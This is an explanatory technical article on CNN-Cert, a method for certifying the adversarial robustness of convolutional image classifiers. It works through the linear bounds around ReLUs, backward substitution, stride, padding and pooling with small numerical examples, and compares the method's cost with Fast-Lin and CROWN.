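# CNN-Cert: linear robustness bounds for convolutional, pooling and residual networks

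## What does CNN-Cert prove about an image classifier?

CNN-Cert is an algorithm that certifies the robustness of convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier. Given a trained network and a single image, it computes a perturbation size within which the network provably keeps its prediction. It does this by enclosing every nonlinear operation in the network between two linear functions, then using those functions to bound the output. Boopathy, Weng and colleagues at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab introduced the algorithm in *CNN-Cert* (2018), which appeared at the AAAI conference the following year.

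An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Attackers can often switch that prediction with a change too small for a person to notice, called an adversarial perturbation. Designers usually tested their defences by attacking them, but Boopathy and colleagues recall that many defences withstood the attacks their designers chose and then failed against attacks that other researchers adapted to them. A certificate proves that no change up to a stated size can switch the prediction, whatever attack is used to find it.

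### Minimum distortion and certified radius

A radius should be stated with the norm used to measure the size of the perturbation. If x₀ is the original image, the perturbation δ is the list of changes to its pixels. The l1 norm of δ is the sum of the absolute changes, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one pixel. An image in MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all. If every pixel shifts by 0.1, the perturbation has size 0.1 in l-infinity, 2.8 in l2 and 78.4 in l1. If only one pixel changes, and it shifts by 0.1, the perturbation has size 0.1 in all three norms.

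The minimum distortion of an image is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. A certified radius is a size within which the prediction provably does not change. It cannot exceed the minimum distortion, so the CNN-Cert paper calls it a certified lower bound. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because any perturbation that changes the prediction is at least as large as the minimum distortion.

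Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, tested a two-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, small enough for an exact solver. They measured the certified radius, the exact minimum distortion and the distortion at which an attack succeeded. Averaged over 100 images in the l-infinity norm, these were 0.0309, 0.0777 and 0.0806, so the certified radius was about 40% of the exact minimum. For large networks the exact minimum is unavailable, so a small certified radius may mean either that the network is fragile or that the proof is loose.

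CNN-Cert also gives a targeted radius for the predicted class c and any other class t. For any perturbation within this radius, the score of c provably stays above the score of t. Within the smallest targeted radius over all t, c provably remains the predicted class.

The certificate covers one image and one norm, and it proves that the prediction stays the same within the certified radius, whether or not that prediction is correct. Rotating an image slightly can change many pixels enough to put it far outside any certified radius. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), a paper on training networks that are easier to certify, listed a better description of the perturbations a network should withstand as one of the major challenges ahead.

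### Why the exact value is out of reach

A neural network alternates weighted sums with a nonlinear activation function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU returns max(y, 0), so it leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If we fix which of these two states each ReLU is in, the whole network becomes a linear function that a linear-programming solver can handle quickly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

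In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver that delays these case splits as long as possible. They ran it on networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to Weng and colleagues, the solver can take a few hours on a single input to a network of that size. The smallest convolutional network in the CNN-Cert experiments has 8,680 hidden neurons.

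Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, so even with faster hardware, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof translates a logical formula into a network, with a small group of ReLUs for each clause. Some allowed input puts the network's output in a given range exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

The original proof had flaws. The translation needs inputs close to 0 or 1, so it requires max(0, s − x) + max(0, x − 1 + s) to lie between 0 and s for some small s. But x = 0.5 also meets this requirement, because both terms are then zero. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired this step and showed that the hardness already appears in networks with just one layer. A follow-up, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), explains that the original proof also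 set no limit on the length of a written solution, although membership in NP requires a polynomial limit. The paper supplies that limit and finds no reason to doubt the result.

Strictly, a certificate answers the complementary question of whether every allowed input keeps the prediction. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies that question as coNP-complete, which is no easier. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that the difficulty does not depend on unusual arrangements of weights that a little noise would break up. As *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes the result, exact verification has no efficient algorithm even with independent Gaussian noise on every parameter, unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP.

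Approximating the minimum distortion is also hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of roughly ln n of the minimum l1 distortion, where n is the number of neurons. So, at least for the l1 norm, a fast certificate cannot be guaranteed to come that close to the true minimum.

CNN-Cert is an incomplete verifier. Complete verifiers always determine whether a statement is true, but their search may take exponential time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that incomplete verifiers replace this search with a polynomial-time relaxation and sometimes fail to prove a true statement.

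### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose the input y to a neuron's ReLU provably stays between two values, l and u, for all allowed perturbations. These are the neuron's intermediate bounds. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns y, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0, so in both cases it is already linear on this range. Only a neuron with l < 0 < u needs a linear relaxation, which is a pair of lines that bound the ReLU from below and above.

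The upper line follows from the shape of the graph. The ReLU is convex, so the chord between its end points (l, 0) and (u, u) never dips below it. That chord is

u(y − l)/(u − l),

and no lower line will do over the whole range, because the chord touches the graph at both ends. Below the ReLU there is a choice. Any line ay with a between 0 and 1 works: for positive y it lies at or under y, and for negative y it lies at or under zero.

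Fast-Lin, the algorithm of Weng and colleagues, sets a = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), picks the slope separately for each neuron: a = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and a = 0 otherwise. This is the adaptive ReLU bound. The reason for it is the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is

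((1 − a)u² + al²)/2.

The expression is linear in a, so its minimum is at a = 0 or a = 1, depending on whether u or |l| is larger. For l = −1 and u = 3, the parallel line leaves an area of 1.5 and the adaptive line leaves 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues certified radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's on two large fully connected networks, but the computation took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. They also bounded the S-shaped functions tanh, sigmoid and arctan with chords and tangents, whereas Fast-Lin covers only ReLU.

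### Backward substitution

A toy network with two pixels shows how the lines combine. Let x₀ = (0.5, 0.5), and let the score of the predicted class minus the score of the target class be

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.

The margin g is 2 at the image, and the prediction holds against the target as long as g stays positive. If each pixel can move by up to 0.6, the input of the first neuron ranges from −0.2 to 2.2 and the input of the second from −1.2 to 1.2, so both neurons need a relaxation.

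The aim is a lower bound on g. The first neuron has a positive weight, so its lower line goes in, which under the adaptive rule is simply y. The second has a negative weight, so its upper line goes in, 0.5(y + 1.2). Substituting both gives

g(x) ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.6 + 1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.4,

a linear function of the pixels.

In a deeper network, the same step repeats from the last layer to the first, a procedure called backward substitution. At each layer, the sign of a neuron's coefficient determines which of its two lines to use. Multiplying the coefficients by the slopes of those lines and by the layer's weights gives the coefficients on the previous layer. The coefficients form an array A, called the coefficient tensor, and the constants form a second term B. In Fast-Lin, the upper and lower bounds on an output share the same A because the two lines at every neuron have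 the same slope, while CROWN needs a separate A for each bound.

Pushing ranges forward from layer to layer would be simpler, but it loses the dependence between neurons. In the toy network, the first ReLU is at least 0 and the second is at most 1.2, which gives only g ≥ −0.2 and certifies nothing. No allowed image reaches both extremes at once, because the two neurons depend on the same two pixels. Backward substitution keeps this dependence by expressing everything in terms of the input.

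### From a linear bound to a radius

At the image, 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.4 equals 1.4. The worst perturbation lowers both pixels by 0.6, which reduces this value by 0.6 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 1.2. So g is at least 0.2, and 0.6 is a certified radius for this target.

In general, the smallest value of A·x + B over all images within distance ε of x₀ is

A·x₀ + B − ε‖A‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and p is the norm that measures the perturbation. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. An l-infinity budget lets every pixel move against its own coefficient, so the cost is the sum of all the absolute coefficients, their l1 norm. An l1 budget does most damage on the one pixel with the largest coefficient, so the l-infinity norm of A applies. The l2 norm is its own dual. For an upper bound the last term changes sign. This closed form explains much of the speed of these methods, since they never have to call an optimization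 solver.

CNN-Cert's stated test checks whether the lower bound on the score of c exceeds the upper bound on the score of t. Weng et al. and Zhang et al. both note that bounding the difference between the two scores directly, as in the toy example, gives a better result.

The intermediate bounds in that example could be computed directly, because the inputs of the first hidden layer are linear in the pixels. For later layers, the algorithm has to work backward. To get l and u for the second layer, it treats that layer as if it were the output and carries its bounds back to the image. It uses those values to draw the lines for the second layer, then repeats the process for the third layer and beyond. Each layer requires its own backward pass through everything before it, and for a fully connected network of m layers with n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues put the total at the order of m²n³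 operations. A loose range in an early layer also widens the relaxations of every later layer.

The formula can't be solved directly for ε because A and B also depend on ε. A larger perturbation widens the ranges, and wider ranges give different lines. The algorithms search by bisection: they try a value, raise it if the proof succeeds, lower it if the proof fails, and stop at a chosen tolerance. In the toy network, a trial at 0.7 produces the bound 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.3, which is 1.3 at the image. Subtracting 1.4 leaves −0.1, so the trial fails, and the search converges to 2/3. The minimum distortion is 1, where the image (1.5, −0.5) has a margin of zero.

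The same network gets a radius of about 0.683 with Fast-Lin's parallel lower line, slightly more than with the adaptive line. A smaller area at one neuron does not guarantee a larger radius, because the area does not reflect how errors at different neurons add up or cancel. The adaptive rule is a heuristic justified by its measured gains.

### Convolutions as matrices

Everything so far assumes fully connected layers, in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, each output depends only on a small patch of the input, often 3 by 3 pixels, and the layer applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position. A layer usually has several filters, each with its own grid of outputs.

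A convolution is a linear operation, so a matrix can represent it. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) gives the matrix for a 3 by 3 filter on a 4 by 4 image. The image becomes a vector of 16 numbers and the 2 by 2 output becomes a vector of 4, so the matrix is 4 by 16. Each row contains the filter's nine weights and seven zeros, with the weights in different positions from row to row.

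Dense unrolling means writing out a convolutional layer as a full matrix and then applying a method for fully connected networks. The certificate remains valid because the matrix computes the same function, but the matrix is large. In the smallest convolutional network that Boopathy and colleagues tested, the first layer slides five 3 by 3 filters over an MNIST digit and produces 3,380 outputs. The unrolled matrix is 3,380 by 784, or about 2.65 million entries. Only 30,420 of these can be nonzero, and they are all copies of 45 weights.

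### The gap in 2018

Fast-Lin and CROWN only handled fully connected layers, so a convolutional network had to be unrolled before they could be applied. The oldest certificate, from Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, limits how fast the output can change by multiplying together the norms of all the weight matrices. It takes little computation, but its guarantees are weak. On a three-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues got an l-infinity radius of 0.00007 from it and 0.02216 from Fast-Lin. Kolter and Wong had reached bounds much like Fast-Lin's through linear programming duality. Dvijotham and colleagues had a different dual method that accepted other activation functions and pooling layers (layers that shrink an image by summarizing small groups of values).

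Boopathy and colleagues compared the field in a table of their own. These are most of its rows, with their judgements:

| Method | Non-trivial bound | Multiple layers | Scalable and efficient | Beyond ReLU | Exploits convolution | Pooling and other structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Product of weight norms (Szegedy and colleagues) | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
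| Dual approach (Kolter and Wong) | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Dual approach (Dvijotham and colleagues) | yes | yes | code not yet released | yes | no | yes |
| Fast-Lin | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| CROWN | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| CNN-Cert | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

CNN-Cert has a yes in every column of the table, which is unsurprising because its authors chose the columns. Exploiting convolution is the only column that separates it from every other method. The method of Dvijotham and colleagues already has a yes for activations and for pooling, and under efficiency it lacks only public code. Some entries are also debatable. The full table lists a semidefinite-programming method by Raghunathan and colleagues as going beyond ReLU, but a similar table in the CROWN paper, which shares three authors with CNN-Cert, lists it as not doing so.

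CNN-Cert's table and reference list also omit *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, which came out in May 2018 with a general way to derive dual bounds for networks composed of many kinds of layer. For ReLU networks under l-infinity perturbations, the computation this method needs grows linearly. CNN-Cert's claim to generality is therefore weaker than the table suggests. Its claim about convolution is more specific. The bounds themselves take the form of convolutions, so the algorithm never builds the large matrix.

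## How are bounds carried through a convolution without unrolling it?

CNN-Cert groups each layer of ReLUs with the convolution after it and gives each output of the pair one upper and one lower linear bound. An output depends only on a small patch of the previous layer, so its bounds need coefficients only for that patch. The patch grows by a few positions per layer as the algorithm substitutes one pair's bounds into the next. Coefficients outside the patch are zero, so the algorithm skips them.

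### One activation and one convolution

Take a single row of values y. Each value passes through a ReLU, and a filter W slides over the results. The output at position p is

z[p] = Σ W[i] · ReLU(y[p + i]) + b,

where i counts the filter's weights from 0 and b is the bias, a constant that the layer adds at every position. For an image, p and i become pairs of coordinates. The sum then also runs over the channels, which are the separate grids of outputs from the previous layer's filters.

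By this stage the algorithm has intermediate bounds l and u for every y, and therefore two lines around every ReLU. Boopathy and colleagues write each line as a slope times a shifted input:

α_L(y + β_L) ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ α_U(y + β_U).

In this notation the chord has α_U = u/(u − l) and β_U = −l. A ReLU that is linear on its range has both slopes equal to 1 or both equal to 0, with no shift. The rest of the derivation needs only two such lines, so it also works for tanh, sigmoid and arctan.

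As before, an upper bound on z[p] takes the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. To write this down for all weights at once, the paper splits the filter into W⁺, which keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones. The filter (2, −1, 3), for example, splits into (2, 0, 3) and (0, −1, 0). The bound is then

z[p] ≤ Σ ( W⁺[i] · α_U[p + i] · (y[p + i] + β_U[p + i]) + W⁻[i] · α_L[p + i] · (y[p + i] + β_L[p + i]) ) + b.

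Collecting everything that multiplies y[p + i] gives the coefficient tensor, and the rest is the constant term:

A[p, i] = W⁺[i] · α_U[p + i] + W⁻[i] · α_L[p + i]

B[p] = Σ ( W⁺[i] · α_U[p + i] · β_U[p + i] + W⁻[i] · α_L[p + i] · β_L[p + i] ) + b

The upper bound is now z[p] ≤ Σ A[p, i] · y[p + i] + B[p]. Swapping U and L everywhere gives the lower bound. Each output has one coefficient per filter weight.

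For implementation, the formulas for B in the main-text table of the CNN-Cert paper are the ones to use. The appendix derivation includes the bias b up to the inequality but omits it from the definitions of B.

### An example with four pixels

Let the image be a row of four pixels with values (2, 0, 0, −2), and let each pixel move by up to 0.5. The first filter is (1, −1) and neither layer has a bias, so

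y₁ = x₁ − x₂, y₂ = x₂ − x₃, y₃ = x₃ − x₄.

At the image these are 2, 0 and 2. Each can move by 1 in either direction, because it adds up changes in two pixels. That gives the following ranges and lines, with the adaptive rule for the lower line:

| Neuron | Range | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 to 3 | y₁ | y₁ |
| y₂ | −1 to 1 | 0.5(y₂ + 1) | y₂ |
| y₃ | 1 to 3 | y₃ | y₃ |

The second filter is (1, 1), so its two outputs are

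z₁ = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) and z₂ = ReLU(y₂) + ReLU(y₃).

Both weights are positive, so both upper bounds use the upper lines:

z₁ ≤ y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.5

z₂ ≤ 0.5y₂ + y₃ + 0.5

The network applies the filter (1, 1) at both positions, but the upper bound has coefficients (1, 0.5) at the first position and (0.5, 1) at the second. The coefficients differ because only y₂ needs a relaxation, and it is the second entry of the first window and the first entry of the second window.

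### Composing with the previous convolution

The bounds are still in terms of y, which is itself the output of a convolution. Substituting y₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂ − x₃ into the first bound gives

z₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂) + 0.5(x₂ − x₃) + 0.5 = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃ + 0.5.

This is the step that Boopathy and colleagues write as A ∗ W, with W now standing for the filter of the earlier layer. In general, the coefficient at offset m in the composed filter is

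(A ∗ W)[p, m] = Σ A[p, i] · W[j], summed over all i and j with i + j = m.

Here the coefficients (1, 0.5) and the filter (1, −1) combine into 1 · 1 = 1 at the first pixel, 1 · (−1) + 0.5 · 1 = −0.5 at the second and 0.5 · (−1) = −0.5 at the third. With several channels, the sum also runs over the channels between the two layers. If the earlier layer has a bias, each coefficient in A multiplies the bias, and the products are added to the constant term.

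At the unperturbed image, the bound equals 2.5. The absolute values of its coefficients add up to 2, so changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can raise the bound by at most 1. Therefore z₁ is at most 3.5.

Interval arithmetic, which passes ranges forward from layer to layer, gives a bound of 3 + 1 = 4. Reaching 4 would require x₂ to be −0.5 in y₁ and 0.5 in y₂ at the same time. In the composed filter, the two contributions of x₂ partly cancel, so the bound falls to 3.5.

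The true maximum is 3. Since y₁ is always positive, z₁ equals x₁ − min(x₂, x₃), which is largest when x₁ = 2.5 and x₂ or x₃ is −0.5. The bound's remaining excess of 0.5 comes from the upper line for the ReLU of y₂. When x₂ and x₃ are both −0.5, y₂ and its ReLU are 0, but the line is at 0.5. The lower bound is exact, because z₁ ≥ y₁ + y₂ = x₁ − x₃, which is at least 1, the true minimum.

The convolutions themselves add no error. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* about GPUPoly, a later verifier that does backward substitution on graphics processors. Its relaxation handles every layer of weighted sums exactly and loses precision only at ReLUs that could be either active or inactive.

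### Why the order of the steps matters

After the substitution, the bound has the same form as the original layer, with coefficients applied to the outputs of an earlier activation. The algorithm can therefore treat A ∗ W as a filter, split it into positive and negative parts, and apply the upper and lower lines of that earlier activation. From here on, the signs of the composed coefficients determine which line is used, and those signs can differ from the signs in any of the network's filters.

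Adding a third layer to the example shows why it helps to compose the filters before attaching the lines. Suppose the network applies ReLUs to z₁ and z₂ and then the filter (1, −1). Both z₁ and z₂ are provably at least 1, so these ReLUs change nothing, and the output is w = z₁ − z₂. Composing (1, −1) with the second filter (1, 1) gives (1, 0, −1), so

w = ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₃).

The neuron y₂ drops out before its relaxation can loosen the bound. The other two neurons are always positive, so w = x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄, which has an exact maximum of 2. Subtracting the finished lower bound on z₂ from the finished upper bound on z₁ would instead give x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5x₃ + x₄ + 0.5, which can reach 2.5.

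The same neuron can also need different lines for different outputs. The second output of the example has the bound

z₂ ≤ 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ − x₄ + 0.5.

If x₂ were the output of an earlier ReLU, CNN-Cert would replace it with its upper line here, where its coefficient is 0.5, and with its lower line in the bound on z₁, where its coefficient is −0.5.

Carrying a bound all the way back to the image can loosen it. Suppose the second filter were (1, −1) instead of (1, 1). The first output would be ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂), and interval arithmetic would bound it by 3 − 0 = 3, which is the true maximum. Backward substitution replaces ReLU(y₂) with its lower line y₂ and gives x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃, which can reach 4 because the line goes down to −1 while the ReLU is never below 0. GPUPoly avoids this by evaluating a candidate bound at every layer on the way back and keeping the best one, as Müller and colleagues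 explain. CNN-Cert's formulas evaluate the bound only at the input.

### How far the coefficients spread

Two filters of width 2 gave a composed filter of width 3. In general, composing with a filter that moves one position at a time (a stride of 1) adds its width minus one. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows that, for any number of such layers, the width of the receptive field is the sum of these increments plus 1. Each layer of 3 by 3 filters adds 2, so after d layers the receptive field is 2d + 1 wide. The bound on one output therefore has coefficients on a 3 by 3 patch of the previous layer, a 5 by 5 patch of the layer before that, and so on.

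Müller and colleagues call the neurons in such a patch a dependence set. In their example, the starting neuron is in a layer of 3 by 3 positions with two channels. A 3 by 3 filter connects it to 18 of the 50 neurons in the previous layer, and a 2 by 2 filter one layer further back extends the patch to 4 by 4, or 32 of 72 neurons. The algorithm finds each set by collecting the direct inputs of every neuron in the previous set. Neurons at the same position in different channels share a dependence set, so the position alone determines which coefficients to store.

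The four-layer MNIST network with 8,680 hidden neurons gives a sense of the proportions. Its three convolutions each have five 3 by 3 filters, and the code that Boopathy and colleagues released lists their output sizes as 3,380, 2,880 and 2,420. One output of the third convolution needs this many coefficients:

| Earlier layer | Values in that layer | Coefficients in the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Second convolution | 24 × 24 × 5 = 2,880 | 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 |
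| First convolution | 26 × 26 × 5 = 3,380 | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 |
| Image | 28 × 28 = 784 | 7 × 7 = 49 |

Each of the third convolution's 2,420 outputs needs intermediate bounds, with its own set of coefficients. The coefficients on the first convolution's outputs total 302,500. Dense unrolling would instead use a row of 3,380 entries for each output, or about 8.2 million entries in all, nearly all of them zero.

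The advantage shrinks with depth. The eight-layer MNIST networks in the same experiments have seven convolutions. An output of the seventh depends on a 15 by 15 patch of the image (225 of 784 pixels) and on a quarter of the first convolution's outputs.

### Locality and weight sharing

A convolution is local because each output depends only on a small patch of the input, and it shares weights because it applies the same filter at every position. The bounds are also local, but their weights are not shared across positions.

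In the formula for A, the weight W[i] is the same at every position p, but the slope α[p + i] belongs to one particular neuron, whose range depends on the image content at that spot. The composed coefficients are therefore not shared across positions. In the example, they are (1, −0.5, −0.5) for the first output and (0.5, 0.5, −1) for the second. If all three neurons were always positive, the coefficients would be (1, 0, −1) for both outputs, and A would be an ordinary filter.

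That rarely happens in a real network, even when the perturbation is tiny. For almost any image, a filter produces positive values at some positions and negative values at others, so some of its ReLUs have slope 1 and others slope 0. The coefficients therefore differ across positions even when no neuron needs a relaxation.

Boopathy and colleagues describe the bound as having "the same convolution form" as the layer, and they use the convolution sign for both. Their indices are more precise and show that A is a collection of small filters, one for each output position.

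The second convolution of the four-layer network has 225 weights. Its coefficient tensor has 45 entries for each of 2,880 outputs, or 129,600 in all. The unrolled matrix would have about 9.7 million entries, so locality reduces storage by a factor of 75. Sharing the bounds' coefficients across the 24 by 24 positions would reduce it by a further factor of 576, but the slopes prevent this.

Every step of the derivation would still hold if the network had a different filter at every position. The coefficient tensor would stay the same size, and only the storage for the weights would grow, from 225 numbers to 129,600.

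Weight sharing still lets the algorithm store W once and use it to carry every output's coefficients back a layer. The coefficients for one output form a small image. Sliding W over this image in reverse spreads each coefficient over the inputs it came from and produces the slightly larger image for the previous layer. Deep-learning libraries call this a transposed convolution and already use it to pass gradients backward during training.

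Skipping the zeros in the unrolled convolution matrix does not change the result, so CNN-Cert should certify the same radius as a method that unrolls the network and uses the same linear bounds on the activations. On an eight-layer MNIST network with adaptive ReLU bounds, Boopathy and colleagues got an average l-infinity radius of 0.0237 from both CNN-Cert and CROWN. In the l1 norm, the radii were 0.1541 and 0.1540. According to the notes to their code, small differences between CNN-Cert and Fast-Lin come from the implementations, because CNN-Cert always takes 15 steps in its search for the radius and Fast-Lin may take fewer.

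### Stride and padding

So far each filter has moved one position at a time and stayed inside its input. Many networks use a larger stride, which makes the output smaller, and pad the edges of the input with zeros, which lets the filter reach the border. The derivation stays the same except for the index, which changes because the filter covers different inputs.

Counting positions from zero, with stride s and a padding of pad zeros on each side, the weight W[i] at output position p multiplies the input at position

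i + s · p − pad.

The slopes in A and the shifts in B come from the neuron at that position rather than the one at p + i. In two dimensions, the rule applies to rows and columns separately.

When a filter of width 3 moves along a row of 28 pixels with a stride of 2 and a padding of 1, output 5 reads pixels 9, 10 and 11, since 2 · 5 − 1 = 9. Output 0 reads positions −1, 0 and 1, where position −1 is a padding zero. The number of outputs is (input + 2 · padding − filter width)/stride + 1, rounded down, which is 14 here. LeanDojo's *TorchLean API*, which documents a library for the proof assistant Lean, uses this formula for the shape of its interval bounds on a convolution. These bounds are a minimum and a maximum for each output position, as in the interval arithmetic above.

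Strides also affect how two layers compose. If the earlier layer has stride s₁ and padding pad₁, and the later one has s₂ and pad₂, applying the index rule twice shows that the pair acts like a single layer with stride s₁ · s₂ and padding s₁ · pad₂ + pad₁. Neighbouring coefficients of the later layer are now s₁ positions apart, so the sum for A ∗ W runs over all i and j with j + s₁ · i = m. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* derives the same stride and padding by following the leftmost and rightmost inputs of each output.

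If both layers are like the one above, their composition has stride 4, padding 3 and a filter 7 wide. With a stride of 1, the composed filter would be 5 wide. Output 3 of the second layer depends on pixels 9 to 15. If a stride is larger than the filter, the filter skips some inputs, and the receptive field has gaps where the coefficients are zero.

The zeros that pad a hidden layer are constants, not neuron outputs, so their coefficients must not be carried back to earlier layers. Carrying them back would apply the earlier filter and its bias at positions that do not exist. Giving the padded positions a slope and a shift of zero prevents this. Outputs near the border therefore have fewer coefficients than outputs in the middle.

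### When an output depends on the whole image

A receptive field that keeps growing eventually covers the whole image. On a 28-pixel-wide image, this takes 14 layers of 3 by 3 filters at stride 1, when the field is 29 pixels wide, but only four layers at stride 2. The layers need padding, or they run out of output positions first. The receptive field of an output in the middle reaches both edges in fewer layers than that of an output in a corner.

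Once the patch covers the image, every pixel has a coefficient and locality gives no savings at that layer. The certificate remains valid, and layers closer to the output still have small patches. Each output of a 3 by 3 convolution depends on only a 3 by 3 patch of the layer directly before it, however deep the network is.

A fully connected layer removes the advantage. Each of its neurons depends on every value in the previous layer, so the coefficients cover that whole layer and every convolutional layer before it. Müller and colleagues treat this case as an ordinary product of full matrices and use dependence sets only for convolutional and residual layers.

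How much this matters depends on where the fully connected layer is and how many neurons it has. Image classifiers usually have one at the end to turn the last grid of values into class scores. In the four-layer MNIST network, it turns 2,420 values into ten scores, so the final backward pass has ten full rows. At the first convolution's outputs, those rows contain 33,800 coefficients in total, about a ninth of what the third convolution needed. The convolutions' intermediate bounds do not involve the fully connected layer, since it comes after them.

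A wide fully connected layer in the middle of the network requires far more coefficients. If the same network had a hidden layer of 1,000 fully connected neurons after its convolutions, their intermediate bounds would need 3.38 million coefficients on the first convolution's outputs.

The formulas for A and B also apply to fully connected layers, because a fully connected layer is a convolution whose filter is as large as its input and so fits in only one position. CNN-Cert then has no locality to exploit and reduces to the older method. Boopathy and colleagues call Fast-Lin and CROWN special cases of CNN-Cert in this sense. On a two-layer fully connected MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin and CNN-Cert with the same bounding lines both certified an average l-infinity radius of 0.0365.

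### Average pooling

An average-pooling layer divides each channel into small windows and outputs the mean of each. For 2 by 2 windows, this is a convolution with four weights of 0.25 and a stride of 2, applied to each channel separately. The layer has no activation function to bound with lines, so its upper and lower bounds both equal the layer itself.

Backward substitution replaces the coefficient on an average-pooled value with a quarter of that coefficient on each of its four inputs. If a 3 by 3 convolution follows the pooling layer, the two layers compose into a filter 6 positions wide. If the pooling layer follows a ReLU, the two form an activation-convolution block, and any looseness comes from the ReLU.

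The CNN-Cert paper covers average pooling in one sentence, which gives the output's range as the average of the input bounds l and u over the window. This range is valid, but it discards the dependence between inputs that the convolution form keeps. Suppose the network in the example averaged y₁ and y₂ directly, before any ReLU. Their ranges are 1 to 3 and −1 to 1, so averaging the bounds gives 0 to 2. As a convolution, the average is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5(x₂ − x₃) = 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₃. The pixel x₂ cancels, which gives the exact range of 0.5 to 1.5.

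## How much faster is this than unrolling the network?

In tests by Boopathy and colleagues, CNN-Cert ran between 3 and 17 times as fast as Fast-Lin on unrolled networks. Much of the speedup comes from skipping zeros, which ordinary sparse-matrix software can also do. When they ran Fast-Lin with sparse matrices, CNN-Cert's lead shrank as the networks grew, and on the largest ones CNN-Cert was slower.

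### Counting the multiplications

Take a network of m convolutional layers with n channels each, where every layer has r by r positions and k by k filters that move one position at a time. Each layer has r²n outputs. To find their intermediate bounds, the algorithm carries their coefficients back one layer at a time. After d layers, each output has a patch about dk positions wide, with roughly d²k²n coefficients. The next composition multiplies every coefficient by k²n filter weights, so for the whole layer it takes about

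r²n · d²k²n · k²n = r²d²k⁴n³

multiplications. Attaching the lines of the activations adds only one more per coefficient.

The algorithm does this for every d and every layer. Summing d² over i layers gives about i³/3, and summing those totals over all m layers gives about m⁴/12. Without the constant factors, the running time is r²m⁴k⁴n³.

The CNN-Cert paper states O(r²m⁶k⁴n³), with m⁶ instead of m⁴, and gives no derivation. O notation gives an upper bound, so the two results are compatible, but the paper's bound is looser. The extra m² might come from the program comparing every position in the old patch with every position in the new one to find the pairs that the filter connects, which would take about d²k² · d²k² comparisons per output instead of d²k² · k².

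The measured times fit the smaller count better. The test networks have no padding, so their grids shrink with depth. With the actual grid sizes, going from six to eight layers of five filters requires 2.8 times as many multiplications. CNN-Cert's running time rose by a factor of 2.8 to 3.0, depending on the norm, whereas growth proportional to m⁶ would give a factor of 5.6.

After dense unrolling, the coefficients and the weights are both r²n × r²n matrices, so multiplying two of them takes (r²n)³ = r⁶n³ multiplications. A public implementation of Fast-Lin, *bound_fastlin_fastlip.py* (Zhang, 2018), does one such product for each earlier layer, after scaling the weights by the ReLU slopes. Every layer needs its own backward pass, so there are about m²/2 products in all. The total number of multiplications is therefore of order r⁶m²n³, as the CNN-Cert paper also states.

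Ignoring constant factors, the unrolled dense network requires r⁴/(m²k⁴) times as many operations as applying CNN-Cert directly. The speedup is therefore largest for wide images, small filters and shallow networks. It does not depend on the number of channels.

The paper's own formula would leave a speedup of r⁴/(m⁴k⁴), which drops to 1 at about nine layers for 28-pixel images and 3 by 3 filters. By the direct count, the dense method always needs more operations. Even when the patch covers a whole layer and no coefficients can be skipped, CNN-Cert multiplies each coefficient by only k²n weights, while the dense method multiplies it by all r²n entries in a row of the weight matrix.

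### Sparse matrices do the same multiplications

A sparse matrix stores only its nonzero entries and their column numbers. To multiply two sparse matrices, the software multiplies each nonzero entry in a row of the left matrix by the nonzero entries in the row of the right matrix that matches the entry's column number. After d layers, a row of coefficients has about d²k²n nonzero entries. Each is multiplied by the k²n nonzero entries in a row of weights, so each output takes about d²k⁴n² multiplications, the same as in the convolutional form.

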